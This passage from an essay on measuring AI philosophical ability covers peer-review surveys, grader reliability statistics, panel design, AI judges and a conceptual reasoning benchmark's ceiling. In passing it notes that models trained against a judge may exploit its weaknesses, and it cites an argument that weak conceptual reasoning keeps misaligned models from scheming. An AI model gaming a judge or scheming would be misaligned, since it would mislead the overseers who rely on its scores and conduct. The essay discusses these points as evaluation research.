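
Surveys of people who knew which reports were AI-written have given conflicting results. The largest comes from AAAI-26, an AI conference that gave each of 22,977 papers a clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,834 survey responses from authors and members of the reviewing committees. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, by the widest margin for spotting technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and more quibbles over minor issues.

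Answering was voluntary, and different people rated the two kinds of review. About 65% of the responses on human reviews came from authors, compared with 29% of those on AI reviews. The human reviews also came with scores that could get a paper rejected, while the AI reviews had no scores or recommendations. Authors whose papers had just been rejected had reason to resent the human reviews, which may be why authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

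Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi (2026) got the opposite result in *How do authors want to use AI for review?*. They gave biologists an AI review of a manuscript that human referees had already reviewed through the service Review Commons. The 109 authors who rated both thought the human reviews showed more insight and scientific understanding, but found the two kinds about equally clear and polite. Two of the three researchers had founded the company that made the AI tool, so any bias on their part should have favoured the AI.

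The two surveys tested AI differently. At AAAI-26, people rated individual reviews. In the Review Commons survey, a single AI review was compared with the combined comments of about three human referees, any of whom might have noticed something important. Review Commons also doesn't accept or reject papers, so authors there had less reason to be angry with their referees.

### Would AI do as well at refereeing philosophy?

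Some of the strengths scientists noticed in AI reviews would be of little use in philosophy. Kim and colleagues sorted 132 favourable comments about the reviews. The largest group, 45 comments, praised statistical and methodological checks, and 28 praised the systems for reading the authors' code. Few philosophy papers contain statistics or code. Another 15 praised the AI for noticing inconsistencies between sections of a paper, which would be just as valuable in philosophy.

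The weaknesses would probably carry over to philosophy. The most common complaint, in 54 of 260 unfavourable comments, was that the AI didn't know what was normal in the field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not releasing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the result, but an expert pointed out that physicists at CERN keep that material internally and nobody expects them to publish it. An AI refereeing a philosophy paper might similarly demand a defence of a premise that everyone in the debate grants for the sake of argument.

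Another 37 comments were about reports that called something missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized a study of future air pollution for not correcting for a known bias in climate models, although the paper described its correction at length. Philosophers already complain about referees who raise objections that the paper answers later.

AI reports also resemble one another. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from different reports on the same paper. When the reports came from two AI systems, 21% of the pairs made essentially the same point, compared with about 3% when they came from two human referees. An AI judge matched the criticisms, and the researchers corrected for its error rate. A philosophy editor who asked three AI systems for reports would therefore get much less than three independent opinions.

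Researchers could test all this in philosophy by combining these studies' methods. They could rewrite human and AI reports in one style, as Zancanaro and colleagues did, and divide them into single objections, as Kim and colleagues did. Specialists who had read the paper could then score each objection with LMCA's rubric, without knowing its source. The human reports would be the hardest to get, because most journals don't publish them.

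## How can a panel be made to detect smaller differences?

Changing who reads which essays can make a panel more sensitive without adding any reading. The other remedies take extra time or money, and some of them raise agreement between graders without making the marks more accurate.

### More essays or more graders

The earlier calculations used a single-grader reliability of 0.34. At that reliability, a study needed about 370 gradings with one grader per essay, or about 870 with five, to have an 80% chance of detecting a quality difference of half a standard deviation.

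Extra essays help more because they reduce two sources of error. One is the luck of which essays ended up in the study, and the other is noise in the grading. Extra graders for the same essays reduce only the noise. If quality accounts for 34% of the variance in marks, then with *n* essays and *k* graders per essay, the variance of a group's average is:

(0.34 + 0.66 ÷ *k*) ÷ *n*

Suppose a researcher can get only 185 gradings per group. If one grader reads each of 185 essays, the variance of the group's mean score is 0.0054. If five graders read each of 37 essays instead, the variance rises to 0.0128, and the chance of detecting the difference falls from 80% to about 44%.

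A prize committee that ranks individual essays needs several graders per essay, though a study that compares averages usually doesn't. In the running example, a single mark is typically off by 8 points. If one essay is truly 6 points better than another and a different grader marks each, the better essay gets the higher mark only about 70% of the time. With five graders for each essay, this rises to 88%.

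Evidence from machine translation supports this. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), professional translators marked errors in the output of up to 15 translation systems. When two translators judged English-to-Chinese systems on a single document, they put only about 65% of pairs of systems in the same order. Over all the documents they had both read, they agreed on more than 90% of pairs. In simulations of repeated studies with a fixed number of ratings, rating each translation once gave more repeatable rankings of the systems than rating half as many documents twice. The researchers warn that other tasks may have different patterns of noise, and philosophy could be one of them.

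The advice also changes when essays are expensive. A model can write another hundred essays for almost nothing, but researchers have to pay philosophers for theirs. The most economical number of graders per essay is roughly √(1.94 × cost of an essay ÷ cost of a grading), where 1.94 is 0.66 ÷ 0.34. If a human essay costs ten times as much as a grading, this gives about four graders per essay.

Researchers can include more AI essays than human essays and assign fewer graders to each AI essay. Giving 40 human essays four graders each and 160 AI essays one grader each takes 320 gradings, the same number as giving four graders each to 40 human and 40 AI essays. The uneven design raises the chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation from about 45% to 56%, and every grader can still read equal numbers of AI and human essays.

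Even if each essay gets only one grader, dividing the essays among more graders improves the chance of detecting a difference. Suppose graders' preferences for AI or human writing vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the earlier illustration. If five people share the 370 gradings, the chance of detecting the difference is at best about 61%. If 37 people grade ten essays each, it is about 77%.

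A study can look far more conclusive than it is if its analysis ignores that each grader reads many texts. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) used real ratings of how toxic social media comments were to simulate comparisons between a good model and a slightly worse one. The same people had rated whole batches of 20 comments. When the analysis ignored this, 500 ratings seemed enough to show a significant difference in accuracy, but it took 2,500 once the analysis allowed for it.

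Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item. Their advice differs from the translation study's because some of their measures compare the whole spread of opinion about an item, and a single rating can't show a spread. For a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, those measures worked best with 40 to 100 ratings per conversation. Testing whether AI essays divide philosophers more than human essays do would also require many graders per essay.

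### Training and severity

Exam boards train graders with sample essays. The graders each mark the same few essays alone, compare their marks with agreed ones, and discuss the reasons for any differences before they grade the actual essays. This can settle what a mark of 70 means, or how many marks to deduct for an unanswered objection, but it can't make a grader find a thought experiment convincing.

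Nobody seems to have measured how much training improves the grading of philosophy essays. In other fields, it doesn't remove all differences in severity. The translators in the study by Riley and colleagues did this kind of rating regularly, but some still called errors major that others called minor.

Training can also spread a bias. If one senior philosopher sets the marks for the sample essays and dislikes formal arguments, the trained graders may agree more closely because they have all learned to mark such arguments down. It would be safer to have philosophers from several schools of thought set the marks, and to choose sample essays that defend opposing views. Training also takes up a larger share of the budget when each grader reads only ten essays.

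Researchers can instead correct for graders' severity after the marking. The simplest way is to subtract each grader's average from their marks. Researchers often also divide by the grader's standard deviation, so that someone who uses the whole scale doesn't count for more than someone who stays between 60 and 70.

Many-facet Rasch models, which take their name from the mathematician Georg Rasch, estimate quality and severity together. On a five-point scale, for example, the model for choosing between a 3 and a 4 is:

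log-odds of a 4 rather than a 3 = essay's quality − grader's severity − height of the step from 3 to 4

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a 4 to the probability of a 3. Suppose the essay's quality is 1 and the step's height is 0. A grader with a severity of 0.5 would choose the 4 over the 3 about 62% of the time, and a more generous grader with a severity of −0.5 would choose it about 82% of the time. Software finds the qualities, severities and step heights that best fit all the marks. It can distinguish a harsh grader from a weak batch of essays only if graders have some essays in common.

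In the running example, severity accounted for 16 of the 64 units of unwanted variance. Removing it perfectly would raise a single grader's reliability from 0.36 to 0.43. Subtracting each grader's average mark won't achieve this if each grader reads a different set of only ten essays. The average of ten marks is typically off by about 3 points because of the particular essays and the grader's reactions to them, while severity has a standard deviation of only 4.

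Some evidence suggests that statistical correction helps with school essays. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, tested how well marks for GCSE English essays predicted pupils' results on other assessments. The predictions improved when several people marked each essay, and also when the researchers adjusted the marks statistically.

Allocating essays well makes most statistical correction for harsh graders unnecessary when comparing averages. Riley and colleagues gave the same translator every system's version of a document, so that a harsh translator would lower every system's scores. In one of their two language pairs, this made the rankings roughly twice as stable as random allocation did. Statistical correction helped most when they allocated the work less carefully. In a philosophy study, the same grader should read the AI and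 human answers to a question, preferably with other essays in between.

Correcting for a grader's overall severity won't help if the grader is harsh only towards AI prose. The model assumes that each grader is equally severe with every essay, so this prejudice would appear as a difference in quality.

### Comparing essays in pairs

If graders choose the better of two essays, severity doesn't matter. Researchers can turn the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each essay a positive number for its strength. Ocampo and colleagues used it to rank arguments. The probability that essay *i* beats essay *j* is:

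strength of *i* ÷ (strength of *i* + strength of *j*)

Suppose essay A beats B in three quarters of their comparisons, and B beats C in two thirds of theirs. Strengths of 6, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, since 6 ÷ (6 + 2) = 3/4 and 2 ÷ (2 + 1) = 2/3. The model then predicts that A would beat C about 86% of the time, or 6 ÷ (6 + 1), even if nobody has compared them. A panel can therefore rank 100 essays without judging all 4,950 possible pairs.

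But the strengths are only relative, since doubling all three would leave every prediction the same. To find out how good A is, researchers have to include some essays of known quality.

Published reliability figures for comparative judgement are high. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons, about three quarters of them from education. One measure, which estimates the share of variation in the final scores that isn't estimation error, had a median of 0.91. For a stricter measure, they split the graders into random halves and correlated the two halves' scores. The median was 0.79, which understates the full panel's reliability because each set of scores uses only half the data.

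These figures describe whole panels, so they shouldn't be compared with the 0.34 for a single journal referee. In most of the datasets, each text appeared in at least 20 comparisons. An earlier analysis cited by Kinnear and colleagues found that reaching a reliability of 0.90 took 26 to 37 comparisons per text. With ordinary marks and a single-grader reliability of 0.34, 18 graders per essay would be enough to reach 0.90. The tasks differ, and comparing may be quicker than marking, but this suggests that the high reliability comes largely from the number of readings. Benton and Gallacher reached the same conclusion about English essays.

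Comparison may still save time. England's exam regulator found that comparison could match the predictive accuracy of double marking in much less time, according to Schools Week's *New method of exams marking could transform teachers workload*. But AQA, an English exam board, warns in *Comparative Judgement* that it can take far more time than current methods when there are many items to judge. For philosophy, comparison probably suits short answers and objections best, because a grader can hold two objections to the same argument in mind at once, while comparing two 8,000-word papers might mean rereading both.

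Pairing texts at random is safer than using an algorithm that chooses each new pair according to earlier results, as some studies do. Such algorithms make the reliability look better than it is, perhaps because they build early flukes into the scores. Among datasets with relatively few comparisons per text, Kinnear and colleagues found an average reliability of 0.92 with these algorithms and 0.85 without them.

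Comparisons can't remove real differences in taste either. In three of the datasets, people compared samples of coffee, ice cream or pizza. Reliability stayed below 0.8 despite more than 100 comparisons per sample, perhaps because people like different foods. Philosophers who disagree about whether originality matters more than rigour may produce similar results.

### Letting graders discuss

Discussion among graders can correct oversights that averaging their scores would not. If one grader notices that an argument is circular and four don't, the average barely reflects the fault. Once the grader points it out, the other four can check for themselves. But discussion can also make four graders abandon a correct view because a confident colleague disagrees.

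The discussions behind LMCA's test set removed most of the large disagreements. They can't show how much of this was correction and how much was conformity, because there was no answer key or comparison group.

Cooper and colleagues did keep every original score, and graders who changed their minds added a new score with a comment explaining why. Researchers need the original scores to calculate how far independent graders agree, and to see whether everyone later moved towards the same person's score. The comments help researchers tell whether a grader moved for a good reason, such as having missed a premise, or a weaker one, such as the other graders seeming sure.

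Researchers could detect conformity by having two groups discuss the same essays separately. If discussion corrects mistakes, the two groups' averages should move closer together. If graders are deferring to one another, marks will converge within each group while the two averages stay apart. Planting errors in the essays would also help, because researchers would know which grader was right.

Discussion also takes a lot of time. The LMCA meetings took seven or eight hours for 52 critiques. Even if only the four graders who scored the whole set attended, that was more than half an hour of graders' time per critique. At 5 to 15 minutes per score, they could have used that time to add at least two more independent scores for each critique. It makes sense to discuss only the largest disagreements and to use the original scores for the main comparison.

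### Adding AI judges

An AI judge can score thousands of essays cheaply and usually gives similar scores when asked again, but those scores can still be inaccurate. The 12 models that Ocampo and colleagues tested changed fewer than 8% of their verdicts between runs, yet the rankings from the best of them correlated only moderately with human workers' rankings (0.33 to 0.48, depending on the statistic).

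Language models without special training have done poorly at grading student essays. Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, had five models score 67 essays from a psychology course. Claude 3.5 gave them 29.1 out of 30 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.6, while the human graders' scores averaged 26.3 and varied nearly four times as much. Agreement with the human scores was low for all five models. But nobody recorded which grader gave which score, so we can't tell how closely a perfect judge would have matched the human scores. Much stronger models have since replaced all five.

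In a study reported in Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026), two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 bioscience essays. They tended to mark weak essays higher than humans did and strong ones lower, and one mark differed from the human one by 40 points out of 100. Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect judge, because some essays get very low marks only because their grader happened to be harsh. If the human marks had a reliability of 0.36, an essay marked 20 points below average would truly be only about 7 points below it, so a perfect judge would seem to mark it up by about 13.

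Training on expert scores can make a judge much better. In the 2026 experiment *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model with public weights, on a few hundred of LMCA's critiques. The model rated each critique from 0 to 9, and the training made ratings close to the expert's more likely. The researchers repeated this with five different splits of the data into training and test critiques. The trained model ranked the test critiques better than the original model did in all five splits, and closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model.

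The improvement was mostly on bad critiques. One test set contained 100 critiques to which the expert had given 0.1 or less:

| Worthless critiques | Number | Original model gave 0.9 or more | Trained model gave 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 58 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 10% | 0% |

One explanation is that the original model mistook fluent, confident prose for good reasoning. Another is that AI judges had chosen many of LMCA's model-written critiques, so the set contains unusually many bad ones that fool AI judges.

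The trained model kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it hadn't just memorised particular phrases. It could still rely on a superficial feature that rewording doesn't change, such as the order in which a critique makes its points.

A judge trained this way will also learn the experts' shared biases. Training on many scores averages out random errors, but if the experts tend to score polished prose too highly, the judge will match them better by doing the same. Testing it on more scores from the same experts won't expose the problem, because those scores contain the same bias. Researchers could check for it by polishing the prose of a bad critique without changing its argument and seeing whether the judge's score rises, or by comparing the judge's scores with those of philosophers who didn't contribute to the training data.

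*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* suggests using such judges to train models to reason better, and its researchers expect those models to find ways of exploiting the judge's weaknesses. A judge used for this shouldn't also grade the trained models' essays, since it would give high grades for exploiting those weaknesses.

An AI judge can make a human panel more sensitive without replacing it. Suppose people grade 185 of a model's essays, and the judge scores those and another 2,000. If the judge's average is higher for the 185 than for the rest, the graded essays were probably better than the model's usual work, and the researcher can lower the panel's average to correct for this. A judge that scores AI writing too generously doesn't bias the correction, which only compares its scores for essays by the same model. If its scores correlate at 0.5 with a philosopher's marks, the correction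 removes up to a quarter of the variance in the model's average grade, which is equivalent to grading about a third more essays. The same method helps with human-written essays only if the researchers have many more of them than the panel grades.

### Agreement on the wrong thing

Asking graders to score something simpler is an easy way to raise inter-rater reliability, which would reach 1 if they scored only word count. When four graders scored LMCA's critique of ethnic quotas for housing, their clarity scores were between 0.97 and 1.00, but their strength scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.70. A study that reported only clarity would look much more precise.

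Scores are more useful the more closely they follow the quality the researcher cares about. Suppose graders score clarity with a reliability of 0.8, and the correlation between clarity and rigour, without grading error, is 0.4. The clarity scores would correlate with rigour at only about 0.36 (0.4 × √0.8). Direct scores for rigour, with a reliability of 0.34, would correlate with it at 0.58. Switching to clarity could also produce a large and highly significant lead for AI essays that were easier to read but no better argued. Researchers should therefore choose what to score before checking which scores graders agree on.

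### A worked design

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI system's short philosophy essays are as well argued as those of philosophers with doctorates. They choose 100 questions and specify which side each essay should defend. The AI system answers each question once, with no discarded drafts, and a philosopher answers it without AI in a supervised room. All the essays are about 1,500 words long and have the same formatting.

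The researchers add undergraduate essays written before ChatGPT's release, half by first-year students and half by final-year students. For 20 other essays, ten by AI and ten by people, they make a second version with a deliberate error in its reasoning. No grader sees both versions of an essay. Each grader marks two essays again six weeks later.

| Essays | Number | Gradings of each | Total gradings |
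|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Philosophers with doctorates | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| First-year undergraduates | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Final-year undergraduates | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Versions with and without a planted error | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Repeats | 80 | 1 | 80 |

A panel of forty graders from several philosophical schools could detect smaller differences if each grader marked 18 essays. At half an hour per essay, marking would take nine hours per grader and 360 hours in total, plus a short training session. Each grader would read the AI and human answers to the same five questions, mixed in random order with the other essays. Graders would score rigour separately from style and would not confer until the researchers had stored their marks.

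With the variances from the running example and the same assumption about graders' tastes, this study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 3.2 marks between the AI system and the philosophers. Using 200 questions with one grader per essay would lower that to about 2.7 marks for the same number of gradings. But the researchers would have to commission another hundred human essays, and they couldn't calculate an ICC for the main essays.

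The undergraduate essays test whether the panel can see a difference that almost certainly exists. If it can't tell first-year students from philosophers with doctorates, it has little chance of ranking an AI system. The planted errors test whether the marks depend on the reasoning. With 20 pairs of versions, the panel should detect the effect if the errors lower an essay's score by about five marks on average, so the researchers need to plant serious errors.

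The repeats show what to improve next time. In the running example, two graders' marks for the same essay typically differ by about 11 points. If a single grader's two marks for an essay typically differ by only 4, recruiting more graders would help more than asking graders to take more care.

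## What does a low or flat score show about an AI system?

Even a well-designed panel produces somewhat noisy scores, so an AI system can fall short of full marks without making any mistakes. Cooper and colleagues estimated the size of this effect for the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which they launched in August 2026.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The index combines three tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
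|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Score critiques as the experts did | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Give answers that are logically consistent with one another | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answer multiple-choice questions on decision theory | 20% | About 100 |

On each test, a score of 0 represents random guessing. The index's ceiling is the weighted average of the three ceilings, 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

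Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. It beat Claude Fable 5, even though Fable 5 does better on many other benchmarks. Stronger models have come out since, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so 73.6 is probably no longer the highest score.

Opus 5 reached about 81% of the estimated ceiling, but this doesn't mean it was 81% as good as a perfect judge of philosophical arguments. Its LMCA score would have to be 56 if it had full marks on ACCoRD and DTBench, or about 69 if it averaged 80 on those two tests.

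A high ACCoRD score is also weak evidence that a model's views are right. The test checks, for example, that a model doesn't rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone. Someone with absurd but consistent opinions about ethics could pass every such check.

### How firm is the ceiling?

According to Epoch AI, the estimate of 85 comes from a test set of only about 50 critiques. If we treat the graders' agreement as an ordinary correlation across 50 critiques, the margin of error runs from about 74 to 91 for the LMCA ceiling and from about 85 to 95 for the index's ceiling. Having more than two graders per critique should narrow these ranges, but the critiques in the original test set shared only 19 positions, which should widen them. Even the low end is well above Opus 5's score, so noise alone can't explain why the model fell short.

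The ceiling also depends on how carefully the experts worked. Cooper and colleagues estimated in 2025 that, on the distance measure described earlier, even a perfect judge would have been 0.126 away from the main grader's test-set scores before she rechecked them. That is more than half of GPT-5's distance of 0.206.

High scores also call for some caution, because a judge could do well by learning which writing styles go with strong critiques in LMCA, without understanding the arguments.

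### When the measure lowers the score

DTBench's questions, by contrast, have correct answers. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the predictor is right 99% of the time, the closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the visible sum is $1,000. Philosophers disagree about what you should do, but even those who reject evidential decision theory can agree about what it recommends. It recommends the action with the best expected result, given what choosing that action tells you about the world. Taking only the closed box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000. The theory therefore recommends taking only the closed box.

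The index uses 407 questions with correct answers, all checked by a second expert. Another 130 questions ask about a model's attitudes, such as whether it would take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. According to Epoch AI, these don't count towards the score because they have no objectively correct answers. Fable 5 got 98% of the 407 right.

A perfect system would therefore score about 100 on DTBench and about 85 on LMCA. The 15-point difference would come entirely from noise in the experts' scores, but the raw scores would make the system look worse at judging philosophical arguments than at decision theory. Raw scores can also make a model look better than it is. Guessing gets 40% on DTBench, so a model that scores 70% is only halfway between guessing and full marks.

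A low score can also come from the way researchers run a test. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used an older version of LMCA and limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Most answers from Qwen3.8-27B reached the limit mid-reasoning, so the researchers reran it with four times the limit. If they had kept the first results, the score would partly have measured how briefly Qwen reasons.

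Even with enough space, a model may not use all the ability it has. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports a follow-up experiment that trained a small model for longer on just 262 expert-rated critiques. The model's ranking error on unfamiliar critiques fell by about half, from 0.111 to 0.053. The paper concludes that models are "under-elicited", meaning that ordinary prompts don't bring out all they can do. It seems unlikely that 262 examples could teach a model philosophy, though they may be enough to teach it one expert's taste. The result also comes from a single split of the data into training and test sets.

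People draw practical conclusions from low scores on conceptual reasoning. Cooper and colleagues want to improve models' conceptual reasoning so that AI can help people think about the risks of advanced AI. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) argues that current systems are safe largely because this weakness stops models that are already somewhat misaligned from scheming. Both positions depend on the weakness being real. The August scores suggest that it was, but ignoring LMCA's ceiling overstates it by up to 15 points.

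### Judging critiques and writing philosophy

The index doesn't test writing. A system could, like many good students, recognise a decisive objection to utilitarianism when shown one but never think of one itself. LMCA also supplies the position and the critique, whereas a philosopher has to find a question worth asking, know what others have said about it, and sustain an argument for thousands of words.

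Good judgement can still help a writer. If a model drafts 50 objections and reliably picks the best, its final objection will be better than its typical draft. But this only works if at least one of the drafts is good. It is also harder to choose among long essays, whose faults may be spread over many pages, than among objections.

Models with high test scores have also fallen short on other kinds of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of its own index of AI capabilities. The tasks weren't philosophy, but the results show why it is risky to infer the quality of a model's essays from an index score.

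### Why scores might stop rising

The best models' scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index rose roughly linearly from late 2024 to August 2026, with no sign of flattening. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate around August 2027. DTBench is already close to that point. Fable 5 got only about eight questions wrong, so scores must level off soon even if models keep getting better at decision theory.

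If LMCA scores level off, the simplest explanation would be that the systems have stopped improving at this kind of judgement. We would then expect scores to settle well below the ceiling, and experts who reread a model's worst misses to keep finding plain errors, such as mistaking a claim about what Aunt Dahlia believes for a moral claim.

Models could stall here while still improving at mathematics and programming. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested "thinking" modes, which let a model reason at length before answering, and found little benefit. Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error was 0.086 with thinking and 0.090 without, and Claude Sonnet 4's was slightly higher with it. They guessed that companies had trained this ability mostly on mathematics and code, and that it didn't carry over. Newer models may benefit more. In a small test for *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, reasoning before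 answering cut Claude Opus 4.8's error from 0.065 to 0.050.

The scores may also have reached **the limit set by the graders' noise**. Researchers could test this by making the scores more reliable, for example by using more graders. By the formulas given earlier, doubling the number of independent graders per critique would raise LMCA's ceiling from 85 to about 92. A model stuck at 84 would then rise to about 91, close to the new ceiling, while a model stuck at 70 would rise only to about 75. Noise would explain nearly all of the first model's shortfall but much less of the second's.

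Until someone does this, a plateau in the high 70s would be hard to interpret, because the highest achievable score could be about that low. Researchers could also ask new experts to choose between the model's score and the original grader's without telling them which is which. If the experts preferred the model's score about half the time, its remaining "errors" would mostly be noise. Cooper and colleagues already expect to add harder arguments and more double-checked scores to keep the highest achievable score above what the best models reach.

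Finally, the work may be **better than graders can recognise**. Mathematicians already face something similar. *Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz called OpenAI's new results impossible to read without AI help. A computer can still check a proof that no expert can follow, but philosophy has only a partial equivalent. Pensatura, an AI philosophy system described in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026), uses the proof checker Lean on arguments written in formal logic. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the premises, but not that anyone should believe the premises.

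To find out whether graders were missing good work, researchers could give them more time and a detailed explanation of each essay. If marks then rose much more for the newest model's essays than for an older model's, the graders had probably missed something. A persuasive explanation might also make a bad essay look good, so researchers should plant errors in some of the essays. If graders gave an argument a low mark, then tried to answer it and couldn't, that would be further evidence that they had missed good work.

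Graders can often appreciate ideas they wouldn't have had themselves. In Kim and colleagues' study of referee reports, no human referee had mentioned 26% of the issues the AI systems raised, but scientists could still assess them. So experts, at least in science, can probably recognise work that is noticeably better than what they can produce. If scores level off while models still write worse essays than good philosophers do, the graders' inability to recognise better work is unlikely to be the reason.

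If a panel meets every year, its standards may also change, as Weinberg suspects happened with Meng and colleagues' philosophers. If a panel raises its standards as fast as the models improve, its marks will stay flat. Researchers could check for this by including some of the previous year's essays, unlabelled, in each new batch. Lower marks for those essays than before would mean that the standards had risen. LMCA largely avoids this problem because every model is measured against the same expert scores until the researchers revise them.

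### What perfect agreement would leave out

If LMCA's graders had agreed about every critique, the ceiling would be 100. Even then, a score of 100 would mean only that a model judged critiques as these graders did, including their mistakes.

Shared mistakes are most likely when all the graders come from one philosophical tradition. Analytic philosophers, who dominate English-speaking departments, value explicit arguments and exact definitions. "Continental philosophy" is a loose name for several traditions that developed mainly in Germany and France. Its practitioners often care more about reading historical texts closely or questioning the terms in which a problem is posed.

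Suppose someone asks an AI system how we can know whether a claim is true. A tidy answer about evidence, logic and a willingness to revise our beliefs might please most analytic graders. A follower of Jacques Derrida, who argued that the meaning of a text is never fully settled, might object that the answer assumes we already know what truth is. An answer devoted mostly to that objection could please the follower of Derrida and disappoint most of the analytic graders. Reading the answers more carefully wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because the graders want different things from an answer.

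LMCA's format suits the analytic approach. It treats philosophy as positions and refutations, and its clarity score penalises writers who intend several meanings at once.

Adding continental philosophers to a panel would make it more representative, but could also produce a misleading reliability figure. If five graders from each tradition gave marks that correlated at 0.5 within a tradition and 0.1 across the two, the average over all 45 pairs would be 0.28. Much of the disagreement behind that figure would be a stable difference in standards, though it would look like ordinary noise. Adding more graders would only give a more precise average of the two standards, and perhaps nobody holds that average standard. It would be better to report agreement within and between the traditions, and to give the AI system a separate score for each tradition.

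A good reply to this worry is that people often recognise a decisive objection whatever school they belong to. In 1902, Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege that a principle in Frege's system led to a contradiction. Frege had spent years trying to derive arithmetic from logic and had strong reason to resist, but he accepted the point within days. Some faults should count against an essay in any tradition. Analytic and continental readers would both object to an essay on Kant that depends on a misquotation or contains an unnoticed contradiction.

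Cooper and colleagues point out that opponents often recognise the same arguments as important, which supports this reply, but the two sides of a debate usually share a tradition. A theist and an atheist who both trained in analytic philosophy may disagree about God and still agree about what makes an argument good. Frege and Russell had even more in common. The reply is therefore more reassuring about graders who hold different conclusions than about graders from different traditions. Researchers could test it by asking graders from two traditions to score objections, some that expose a contradiction or a misquotation and others that appeal to an intuition. If the reply is right, graders from both traditions should agree closely about the contradictions and misquotations, even if they disagree about the intuitions.
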